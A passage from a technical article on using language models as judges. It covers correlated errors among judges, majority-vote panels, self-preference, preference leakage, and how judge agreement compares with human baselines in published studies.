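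The range is fairly narrow here because people and Nemotron rarely disagreed about which answers were correct. Preferences are harder to agree on, so the range can be wider. If a judge matched people on 85% of pairs and also matched the labels on 85%, the labels could match people on anywhere from 70% to 100% of pairs.

### When two judges agree more with each other than with people

The 81.5% estimate does not assume that L and J make independent mistakes about what people prefer. That would be a different assumption, and it is one that published agreement rates can test. If two judges match people at rates p and q, and their misses are independent, they should agree with each other on

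pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of pairs. For judges that beat a coin toss, this is never higher than the smaller of p and q. Even a judge that always matched people would agree with an 85% judge on only 85% of pairs. So if two judges agree with each other more often than the worse one agrees with people, they must be missing some of the same pairs. In the example above, J misses 15% of pairs and L departs from it on only 5%, so both are wrong together on at least 10%.

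Zheng and colleagues report that, with ties left out, GPT-4 matched Chatbot Arena voters 87% of the time and Claude-v1 matched them 84% of the time. If the two judges' disagreements with voters were independent, the judges would agree with each other about 75% of the time (0.87 × 0.84 + 0.13 × 0.16). Zheng and colleagues report 95%. If all three figures described the same votes, both judges would have disagreed with the voters on 12% of them, compared with 2% under independence.

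However, the figures aren't based on the same set of votes, because each comparison excludes cases that either of its two sides called a tie. Pairs on which both judges chose a winner are probably easier, and both judges would match voters more often on those.

This can't explain the whole gap. Combining the rates with and without ties shows that GPT-4 chose a winner on about 90% of the pairs where Claude-v1 did. If Claude-v1 did no better than guessing on the other 10%, it would have matched voters on about 88% of the pairs where both judges chose a winner. If the two judges' misses were also independent, they could have agreed on at most 88% of those pairs.

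A more serious problem is that each pair had only one voter. Two judges that always picked the answer most people prefer would both disagree with the voter whenever unusual tastes or a careless click led to a different choice. On MT-Bench, two people agreed on about 81% of pairs without ties. If everyone has the same chance of departing from the majority view on every pair, that chance is about 11%. The two judges would then both disagree with about 11% of votes, close to the 12% calculated above.

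The Arena figures therefore rule out independent misses, but they don't show that the two judges were wrong about what most people prefer. Testing that requires a reference that doesn't depend on one person's vote.

### Measuring shared errors directly

Questions with an answer key avoid the noise of single votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions). For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at the questions both got wrong, because accurate models often agree simply by being right.

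When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

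Choosing models from different companies reduced the overlap in their errors only a little. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company overlapped by about 2 percentage points more on Helm and 7 more on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key. The grading model overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted their wrong answers when it had made the same mistake. It also underrated stronger models, whose correct answers it sometimes marked wrong. Shared errors can therefore change which system looks better, because they don't average out as random noise would.

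This measure doesn't carry over to preference pairs, because two judges that are both wrong about a pair have necessarily picked the same response. What matters there is how often their misses fall on the same pairs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure of exactly that, called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

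Here c_obs is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The formula has the form of Cohen's kappa, but the chance level comes from the two accuracies rather than how often each side chooses A. A value of 0 means the errors overlap no more than chance would produce. For the Arena figures, k is (0.95 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75), or 0.80, with the same two caveats as before. An auditor who knows only how often two models agree can't calculate k, because it requires both accuracies.

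Goel and colleagues extend error consistency to chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the models' probabilities. If one model splits its probability 51:49 between two options and another splits it 49:51, CAPA counts this as about half an agreement rather than a complete disagreement. With two options and no probabilities, CAPA equals error consistency.

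One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. The overlap was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

In another experiment, nine judge models marked the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. After adjusting for the answering models' real accuracy, all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. A judge from another developer that takes no part in the loop can therefore still make the same mistakes as the models in it.

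Both studies used questions with a right answer and models that are now at least a year and a half old. They show that independence is a poor default assumption, but they don't measure how much today's judges overlap on matters of taste.

### Would a panel of judges help?

If one outside judge might share the labels' mistakes, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take a majority vote. The idea goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are each right more often than not and err independently, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, with a probability that approaches certainty.

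In their influential paper *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for using panels of language models as judges. They replaced GPT-4 with three smaller models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did on answers to factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset (a kappa of 0.763 against 0.627). Its ranking of chatbots also correlated better with Chatbot Arena's (0.917 against 0.817).

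Voting was only part of the reason. On Natural Questions, each of the three small models alone beat GPT-4, and the best of them reached a kappa of 0.749. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.725. On another dataset, HotpotQA, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. The panel's clearer advantage was that its members' biases partly cancelled out. Across a range of models, the deviations of the panel's scores from human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

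A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much this matters, using nine judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people, which one careless answer could hardly affect.

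Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth as

n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ̄),

where φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. This is the design effect from the planning of an audit, applied to judges instead of prompts. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

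The panel matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, and its best single judge did so on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same accuracies would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Some of the overlap may come from items that are hard for everyone. Kohli's simulation accounted for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them, but this difficulty explained only 7% of the gap in the main analysis. Other items may be hard only for language models, but errors on them still count as shared errors if the goal is to predict people's judgments. People's errors also overlap, though less. By a rough estimate, ten people were worth 5.8 independent votes on the same items.

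Kohli repeated the test on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, which have known winners. The nine judges were worth 1.99 independent votes. The panel was right on 92.7% of pairs and the best single judge on 95.5%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right on 99.5%. Picking the best judge requires labels, so someone without any might still prefer the panel to a judge chosen at random. More elaborate voting rules didn't help much. The best of the stable methods closed 11% of the gap to independence on one dataset and less on the others, even though some of these methods used the correct answers to weight the judges.

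Drawing the panel from many developers did not ensure that the judges were independent. On the sentence task, each of the three most similar pairs of judges combined models from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Models from the same family were only slightly more alike than average on that task. The difference was larger on the preference pairs, about 0.11, so using a judge from an outside developer does add some independence.

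Asking the same model several times adds even less information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes by Qwen3 models on LLMBar, a set of response pairs with known winners. By Kohli's formula, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 give as much information as 1.04 independent votes. For MiniMax models the correlation was about 0.7, so five votes equal about 1.3 independent ones.

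*LLMAdBench*, the benchmark on where to place advertisements, tests a panel of more recent models against people's actual preferences. The eight judges include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers took the majority verdict on each item. They also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on human preferences from other conversations in the benchmark. These are the shares of human labels that each one matched, with ties as a third label:

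| Judge | Ad marked as sponsored | Ad not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority of the eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The vote did no better than the best single judge, and the small trained model beat both. On average, pairs of the eight judges agreed on 63–65% of items, more often than any one judge agreed with people.

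The model judges also shared a bias that a vote among them could not remove. When the advertisement was not marked as sponsored, people most often preferred it late in the answer, but seven of the eight judges preferred it at the very end. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the end position 69% of its total preference score, compared with 28% for people.

On the unmarked advertisements, the trained model's lead over GPT-5.4, the best of the eight panel judges there, comes from recognising 53% of the ties that people declared, while GPT-5.4 recognised 3%. When people picked a winner, GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate. Other panel judges recognised up to 38% of the ties but were less accurate than GPT-5.4 when people picked a winner. Training also corrected the small model's strong lean towards the second answer, raising its accuracy from 12% to 50% on items where people preferred the first. The model may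 have picked up habits of these particular annotators, since they labelled both the training and the test conversations.

A panel is still useful for deciding which pairs to show to people. In Kohli's main test, the majority verdict was right on 91% of the items where all nine judges agreed, but on only 63% of the rest. An auditor with a limited budget for human labels could spend most of it on split verdicts, but should spend some on unanimous ones, because mistakes that every judge makes appear only there.

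## Which biases does an outside judge remove, and which remain?

An outside judge removes the bias that comes from a model favoring its own answers, or those of models trained on its text. It doesn't remove preferences that models from different developers share, and it often misjudges answers to questions it would get wrong itself.

### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference if it favours its own answers more than their quality justifies. Its win rate against other models can't show this, because a strong model should often prefer its own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares the average scores that ten recent judges gave to their own work and to other models' work. Kimi K2.6 scored its own work 1.09 points higher and GPT-5.5 0.86 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. These gaps mix bias with real differences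 in quality, and the paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappears once it controls for such confounds.

One way to hold quality fixed is to have several judges rank the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names does very little to reduce it.

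This method has different judges rank the same answer. Suppose a model gives the wrong dose for a drug because it learned the wrong figure. It will use the same figure as a judge, so it will rank its own answer higher than judges that have the right one. But it might rank the same wrong answer from any other model just as highly, in which case it has no special preference for its own.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two explanations by keeping the judge the same and changing the answer. They take questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own. Then they swap in an answer from a third model that was also worse than the reference model's, and record the probability again. Self-preference is the average difference,

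s(own answer) − s(other model's answer),

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the worse answer. A judge that votes for its own bad answers 40% of the time and for other models' bad answers 35% of the time has a self-preference of only 5 points.

The researchers reran four earlier experiments with this correction, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the correction removed 89.6% of the self-preference measured with the original method, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On a reading test, for example, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers even more often.

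Some judges kept a real bias. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, 22.9 of Gemma-2-9B's original 43.5 points of bias remained. Among three Qwen2.5 judges on the same set, the remaining bias grew with size, from 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Three models from one family can't establish a trend, but these results are a reason not to assume that the problem disappears in larger models. AlpacaEval has no answer key, so a majority of three other language models decided which answers were worse, and quality was controlled for only as well as that panel could judge it.

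Self-preference may be negligible when answers are easy to check. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) used Qwen3.6-Plus to grade ten models, including itself. Two judges from other developers then regraded all 16,800 answers. Compared with them, the Qwen judge showed no significant bias towards its own answers, and the sign of the small difference depended on which of the two judges it was compared with.

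An outside judge removes whatever error comes from a model judging its own responses. If the original judge erred because it lacked the knowledge to answer the question, switching helps only if the outside judge has that knowledge.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour another model's answers if that model was trained on data from a model related to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways the judge and the data-generating model can be related. They can be the same model, one can descend from the other through training, or both can belong to one family, such as GPT.

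To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. Then they compared the students two at a time, with the models that had taught them as judges. Let w be the win rate that a student gets from its own teacher, and w̄ the average of the win rates it gets from the two teachers. The preference leakage score is

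(w − w̄)/w̄,

averaged over the two students. If each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 62% and the other teacher gives that student 38%, w̄ is 50% and the score is 24%.

That is about what happened with GPT-4o and Gemini. The score was 23.6% when the students were copies of Mistral-7B and 27.9% when they were copies of Qwen-2.5-14B. If the students were otherwise equally good, an evaluator using GPT-4o as the judge would have reached the opposite conclusion from one using Gemini.

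Li and colleagues then varied the relation, using the Mistral students:

| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (e.g. GPT-4o data, GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (e.g. GPT-4o data, GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge) | 2.8% |

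Whether a judge was related through training to the model it judged mattered much more than which company made the judge. A model that another company trained on GPT-4o's answers could be a worse judge of other models trained on GPT-4o's answers than an old GPT model would be. This makes it hard for auditors to choose a judge, because developers rarely disclose where their training data came from.

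The bias didn't depend on the judges recognising their students, since they did no better than chance when asked to pick out their own student's answers. But a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried traces of the teacher. Rewriting them to remove their style but keep the content cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0% in a later run. Telling the judge to avoid the bias didn't help in a separate test.

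The effect was much smaller when the teachers only labelled preference pairs. Students trained with DPO on these labels had a leakage score of 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that imitated the teacher's text. The origin of the responses therefore matters to an auditor at least as much as the origin of the labels.

A low score doesn't prove that a judge is neutral. The scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were −0.1% and 1.7%. Neither may have favoured its own student, or both may have rewarded similar features and favoured both students over anything else. In the second case, replacing GPT-4o with Llama would seem to bring in an outside judge but change almost nothing. The score also can't distinguish bias from a difference in standards. If one teacher rewards brevity and its student learned to be brief, somebody still has to find out whether readers want brief answers.

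### Scoring the same answers with another family

Evaluators can test for these problems by having a judge from another model family score the same answers. If an improvement disappears, it was probably specific to the first judge's family.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used this check on a method that searches for better prompts. Llama 3.3 compared the outputs of candidate prompts during the search and also scored the final results, so the winning prompts might have won only because they suited Llama. The researchers took ten prompts from their method and ten from an older method, SPO, and had four other judges score the saved outputs from 1 to 5.

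| Judge | New method | SPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (original) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

The gain held under every judge, and it was slightly larger under two of the outside judges than under Llama. But this was a fairly weak test, because all five judges compared the outputs with a reference answer, which leaves less room for a judge's own preferences. SPO also selects prompts with a model judge, so any advantage from suiting Llama may have raised scores on both sides of the comparison.

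Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, ran a similar check on an agent that writes reports with citations. The agent and its judges were all OpenAI models. Rewriting the agent's prompts raised its citation score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.079 on 500 new tasks. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore the citations on 12 of those tasks, where the gain was 0.129 under Claude and 0.069 under the OpenAI judges.

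The results on the 500 tasks imply that the gain had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across tasks. If it varied as much across the 12 tasks, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2, so neither differs clearly from zero. The check gives no sign that the OpenAI judges inflated the gain, but with only 12 tasks it could easily have missed such inflation.

To check the judges against a person, one of the researchers also labelled 48 citations for whether the source supported the claim and whether it was relevant, without seeing the judges' decisions. For each question, 45 citations were usable. These were single citations paired with the claims they should support, not preference pairs. On support, the OpenAI judge and Claude each matched the person 80.0% of the time. On relevance, Claude matched 91.1% of the time and the OpenAI judge 77.8%. The OpenAI judge was too strict in all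 ten of its mistakes on relevance, which is the opposite of favouritism.

Comparing judges can reveal only the biases on which they differ. If every judge gives extra credit for a confident tone, confident responses will keep that advantage whichever judge is used.

### What three developers' judges missed in DSArena

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with people who had a stake in the result. On its website, users upload a dataset and ask for an analysis. Two AI agents each produce a full report, with figures, tables and code, and the user picks the better one without knowing which model wrote it. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

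The researchers sampled 500 of these comparisons and gave them to GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, each from a different developer. The judges matched the users' votes 66.2%, 67.2% and 66.6% of the time, respectively. Ties weren't allowed, so a coin toss would have matched 50%. Switching to another developer's model changed the agreement rate by at most one percentage point.

The judges and users tended to choose different kinds of report:

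| Report chosen | Users | Average of the judges |
|---|---|---|
| The one with more figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| The one with more pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| The one finished sooner | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| The one with more tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| The one with more generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

The 13-point gap on figures has a margin of error from 6.5 to 19.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps on word count and number of tables were under 3 points, which suggests users weren't simply rewarding bulk. In the full set of votes, figures still predicted a win after the researchers adjusted for which models were competing and for the reports' other features.

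The judges' written explanations focused on validation, consistent numbers and statistical support. One comparison involved a survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event such as a death or a cancelled subscription. The user chose the report with the stronger charts. All three judges chose the other one, and two of their explanations cited its correct handling of cases where the event hadn't happened yet. That report also avoided the common mistake of treating the lack of a significant difference between groups as evidence that the groups were the same.

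Replacing the users with a judge would also have changed the leaderboard. Sun and colleagues ranked the 12 models once by the users' votes and once by each judge's verdicts on the same 500 comparisons. The rank correlation with the users' leaderboard was 0.643 for Claude, 0.538 for MiMo and 0.455 for GPT. With only 12 models, a standard test can't distinguish a rank correlation from zero unless it is at least nearly 0.6. Some of the mismatch is noise, because each model appeared only about 83 times on average, but these correlations are weak support for replacing the votes.

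It isn't clear how close to the users a judge could have come, because each comparison had only one voter.

### Who is right when users choose the less correct report?

In 37 of the 500 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. GPT and MiMo each chose the more correct report in 29 of these (78.4%), Claude chose it in 25 (67.6%), and the users chose it in 15 (40.5%).

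The judges may have been right and the users distracted by the charts. People who ask for an analysis presumably want true conclusions, and users gave "more accurate" as a reason for 48.5% of the votes that came with reasons. Sun and colleagues suggest that users look for the main findings quickly and don't check the whole method. Some users may also be unable to spot statistical errors, and so wouldn't penalise them.

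But the judges themselves had decided which report was more correct, so their high scores mainly show that they usually followed their own assessment. No independent reviewer checked the 37 reports. Judges also have superficial preferences. They were more likely than users to choose reports with more tool calls and files, and Sun and colleagues warn that rewarding explicit caveats and limitations can undervalue useful exploration and clear communication. The user who uploaded the data is best placed to notice when a report lists many checks but answers the wrong question.

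The sample is also small. With 15 of 37, the users' true rate could be between about 26% and 57%, so they may have been indifferent to the judges' idea of correctness rather than averse to it.

A user's vote is a mistake if they would change it after someone explained the error to them, and matching such votes would make a judge worse. But some users might keep their choice, perhaps because the error doesn't affect the decision at hand, and in that case the judge failed to predict their preference. An experiment could distinguish the two cases by having a statistician review both reports, explaining the findings to the users and letting them vote again.

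Until then, the answer depends on the purpose. If a developer wants to know which report users will pick, the users' vote is correct by definition. If the reports will inform a medical or financial decision, a qualified person needs to label correctness separately. A single preference label hides the conflict between what users prefer and what is correct, whichever report it favors.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a judge should first check whether each response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if the responses are equal on both. This order works well for a question with one right answer, but it is less convincing for two long reports, where a small error in one could outweigh any advantage it has in clarity.

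### Can a judge grade a question that it can't answer?

Favouring the more correct answer is useful only if the judge can tell which one it is. JudgeBench tests this with 350 pairs from difficult exams, puzzles, maths contests and coding problems. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each pair has one right and one wrong answer, both by GPT-4o, so a judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

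GPT-4o scored 50.9% as a judge with a simple prompt and 56.6% with a better one. Tan and colleagues describe the first result as no better than guessing, which slightly understates it. They showed each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as errors, so a judge that picked at random each time would score only 25%. Models that reason at length before answering soon did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 75.4%, and o3-mini reached 80.9% in early 2025. All of these models are now far behind the best ones, so their scores are little evidence of what a current judge can do.

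The comparison between judging and solving has aged better. The researchers also asked four models to solve the problems themselves:

| Model | Solved the problem | Picked the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

Overall, judging answers was hardly easier than solving the problems, even though one of the answers shown was correct. The results varied by subject. In maths, GPT-4o solved 59% of the problems and judged 75% correctly. In coding, Claude solved 88% and judged only 64% correctly, perhaps because a subtle bug is hard to see without running the program.

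These are averages, and they don't show whether a judge fails on the same questions that it can't solve. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this directly. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and experts marked every response as right or wrong. Five of the models then judged pairs of one right and one wrong response. They did this with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, and with a correct answer written by a person. These are the kappas with the experts for four of the judges:

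| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
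| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it had answered wrongly. A human reference closed most of the gap, so although those questions may also be harder in general, that can't be the main reason. The judges could compare a response with the right answer once they were given it. When GPT-4o wrote out its own answer first, it did worse, because it then marked the responses against its own wrong answer.

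This also explains why incompetence can look like self-preference. A judge is least reliable on the questions it gets wrong itself, and researchers use those same questions to measure its unearned votes for itself. In a separate test with single responses, Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, and that giving the judges human reference answers narrowed this difference.

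A stronger outside judge can help in the same way as a reference. Wu and colleagues found that when two prompts led to different answers on a task about geometric shapes, Llama 3.3 picked the better answer 59% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87%. The benefit came from Claude's greater ability, so an outside judge that shared Llama's errors in geometry would not have provided it.

A model can write the reference, as long as the reference is right. Across the five judges, on questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with human-verified answers from GPT-4o. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references. References can also be flawed by accident. Krumdick and colleagues found wrong answers or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions.

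Each finance question took about an hour to write, answer and check, but the same reference answer can be used to judge every response to that question, and six responses can form up to 15 pairs. The method works only for questions that have a right answer.

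## Is there a single human answer for the judge to match?

Many preference pairs have no single human answer. People choose different responses, and researchers combine their votes into one "human label", usually by taking the majority choice. A judge can match that label more often than people match one another, even if it judges no better than they do.

### Why people disagree about a pair

Someone asks a chatbot for a message declining a wedding invitation. One response is warm and long, and the other is brief and polite. Two people label the pair and choose differently, which could happen for several reasons. One of them may have misread the request or clicked the wrong button. They may have different tastes, in which case they would make the same choices again next week. The instructions may ask for the "more helpful" message without saying whether brevity helps. Or both people may think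 both messages are good, and have picked one only because the form required a choice.

In all four cases, the data show one vote for each response, but the remedies differ. More votes average out careless mistakes, clearer instructions settle what counts as helpful, and a tie option lets people report that both responses are fine. Nothing removes a difference in taste, and a developer who wants to please both people shouldn't try to remove it.

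*Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes of disagreement by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotators. It also separates systematic disagreement, which a model can learn to predict, from random disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines 100 disagreements from each of two preference datasets. Some came from differences in personal taste or in how people thought a response should be organised. People also disagreed about refusals, even when both responses were refusals.

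Some disagreements are removed before anyone audits the data, as ties are in ShopRank-Bench. According to *Diverging Preferences*, the original release of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, leaves out samples with high disagreement.

### What a majority label hides

Ana, Ben and Chloe each judge ten pairs, with no ties. They all agree on four pairs. On the other six they split two to one, and each of them is outvoted twice. Ana and Ben agree on the four unanimous pairs and the two on which they outvoted Chloe, so they match on 60%, as do any two of the three. If the majority's choice is used as the label, a judge that matches the label on every pair matches each person on only 80%.

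Even a judge with no special ability can agree more often with a majority vote than with a single person. Suppose each person independently has an 80% chance of picking the more popular response on every pair. Two people then match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. The majority of three people picks the more popular response 89.6% of the time, because the vote cancels some individual departures. A fourth person who chooses the same way would match that majority on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8% of pairs. If a language model took the fourth person's place, a paper could report that it agrees with humans more often than humans agree with one another.

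The model agrees with the human majority 73.8% of the time. The fair comparison is the matched human baseline, which is how often one held-out person agrees with the majority of the others, and it is also 73.8%.

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, used language models to judge how persuasive machine-written arguments were, and checked one of the judges, GPT-5-mini, against people. The test had 50 pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each of the 288 participants judged ten pairs and had to pick a winner, so each pair received about 58 votes. GPT-5-mini picked the majority's choice on 72.0% of pairs, while two people judging the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time.

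The 16-point gap overstates the judge's lead. If a share p of people prefers the more popular argument, two people agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.5 + 2(p − 0.5)².

Setting this to 56% gives a p of about 67%. If the split varied between pairs, the average p would be lower, so a typical person would match the majority on at most about 67% of pairs. GPT-5-mini's lead over that person could be as small as 5 points. With 50 pairs, the Wilson interval around 72.0% runs from 58% to 83%, so a lead that small could easily be due to chance.

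By the same calculation, even a judge that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual participant at most about 67% of the time. If three random participants had labelled each pair, they would have split two to one on about two-thirds of the pairs.

Comparing the judge with one person at a time avoids the mismatch. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a judge predicts which of two answers a student with a given profile would prefer. Two of the researchers made the same 204 predictions and agreed with each other on 142 (70%). The judge picked their shared answer on 119 of those. On the other 62, it matched one researcher or the other, which adds an average of 31 matches per researcher. Its average agreement with a researcher was (119 + 31)/204, or 74%. Both the judge and the second researcher were compared with one individual's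 choices, so the figures support the conclusion that the judge did about as well as a second careful reader.

### Judges that seem superhuman

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested how often a claim to outperform people survives a matched baseline. They reanalysed three software engineering benchmarks, in which people and models rate single items on five-point scales:

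- 1,163 summaries of code, with three human ratings each for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency
- 400 commit messages, which describe a change to a program, with six raters scoring how well each explains what changed and why
- 124 snippets of Java code, with nine raters scoring readability

They sorted the items into high, partial and low consensus. For the summaries, these levels meant that all three ratings matched, two matched, or all three differed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for more than two raters and can penalise small disagreements less than large ones.

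The usual comparison sets the judge's agreement with the median human rating against people's agreement with one another. He and colleagues call the difference the raw gap. They then replaced the human side with the matched baseline, holding out each rater in turn and comparing that person with the median of the others. These are the results for the best judge from each original study:

| Items | Judge with the median | People with one another | Held-out person with the others' median |
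|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, all 124 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Commit messages ("why"), all 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages ("why"), 200 with low consensus | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Content adequacy, 23 Java summaries with low consensus | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Content adequacy, 68 Python summaries with low consensus | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

On readability, a held-out person scores 0.40 and Mistral Large scores 0.28. The 0.12 difference isn't statistically significant, so this benchmark doesn't prove that the judge is worse than a person, but it does remove the reason for thinking the judge is better, which was its apparent lead over people of 0.28 to 0.23. On the contested commit messages, GPT-4's lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06, which could also be chance.

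The matched baseline makes almost no difference on the contested summaries, partly because holding out one rater leaves only two, too few to cancel much noise. A more important reason is how the researchers selected these summaries.

The selection effect is easiest to see with preference pairs. If we keep only the pairs on which Ana and Ben disagreed, their agreement with each other is zero by construction. Anyone else who judges these pairs must side with either Ana or Ben, and so matches them half the time on average. Even a coin toss would therefore agree with Ana and Ben more often than they agree with each other.

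He and colleagues checked for this effect by having one of the three human raters act as the judge. They called a summary contested if the other two raters disagreed. On those summaries, the held-out rater appeared to beat the human baseline by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo under the same procedure. A lead on contested items is therefore not evidence of superhuman judgment. The commit messages had six raters, so three could decide which items were contested while the other three supplied the baseline. With that split, GPT-4's lead fell to 0.03.

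The original judges were older models, so the researchers also ran three recent ones. The table gives each judge's agreement with the median over all items:

| Task | Held-out person | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Content adequacy, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Commit messages, "what" | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
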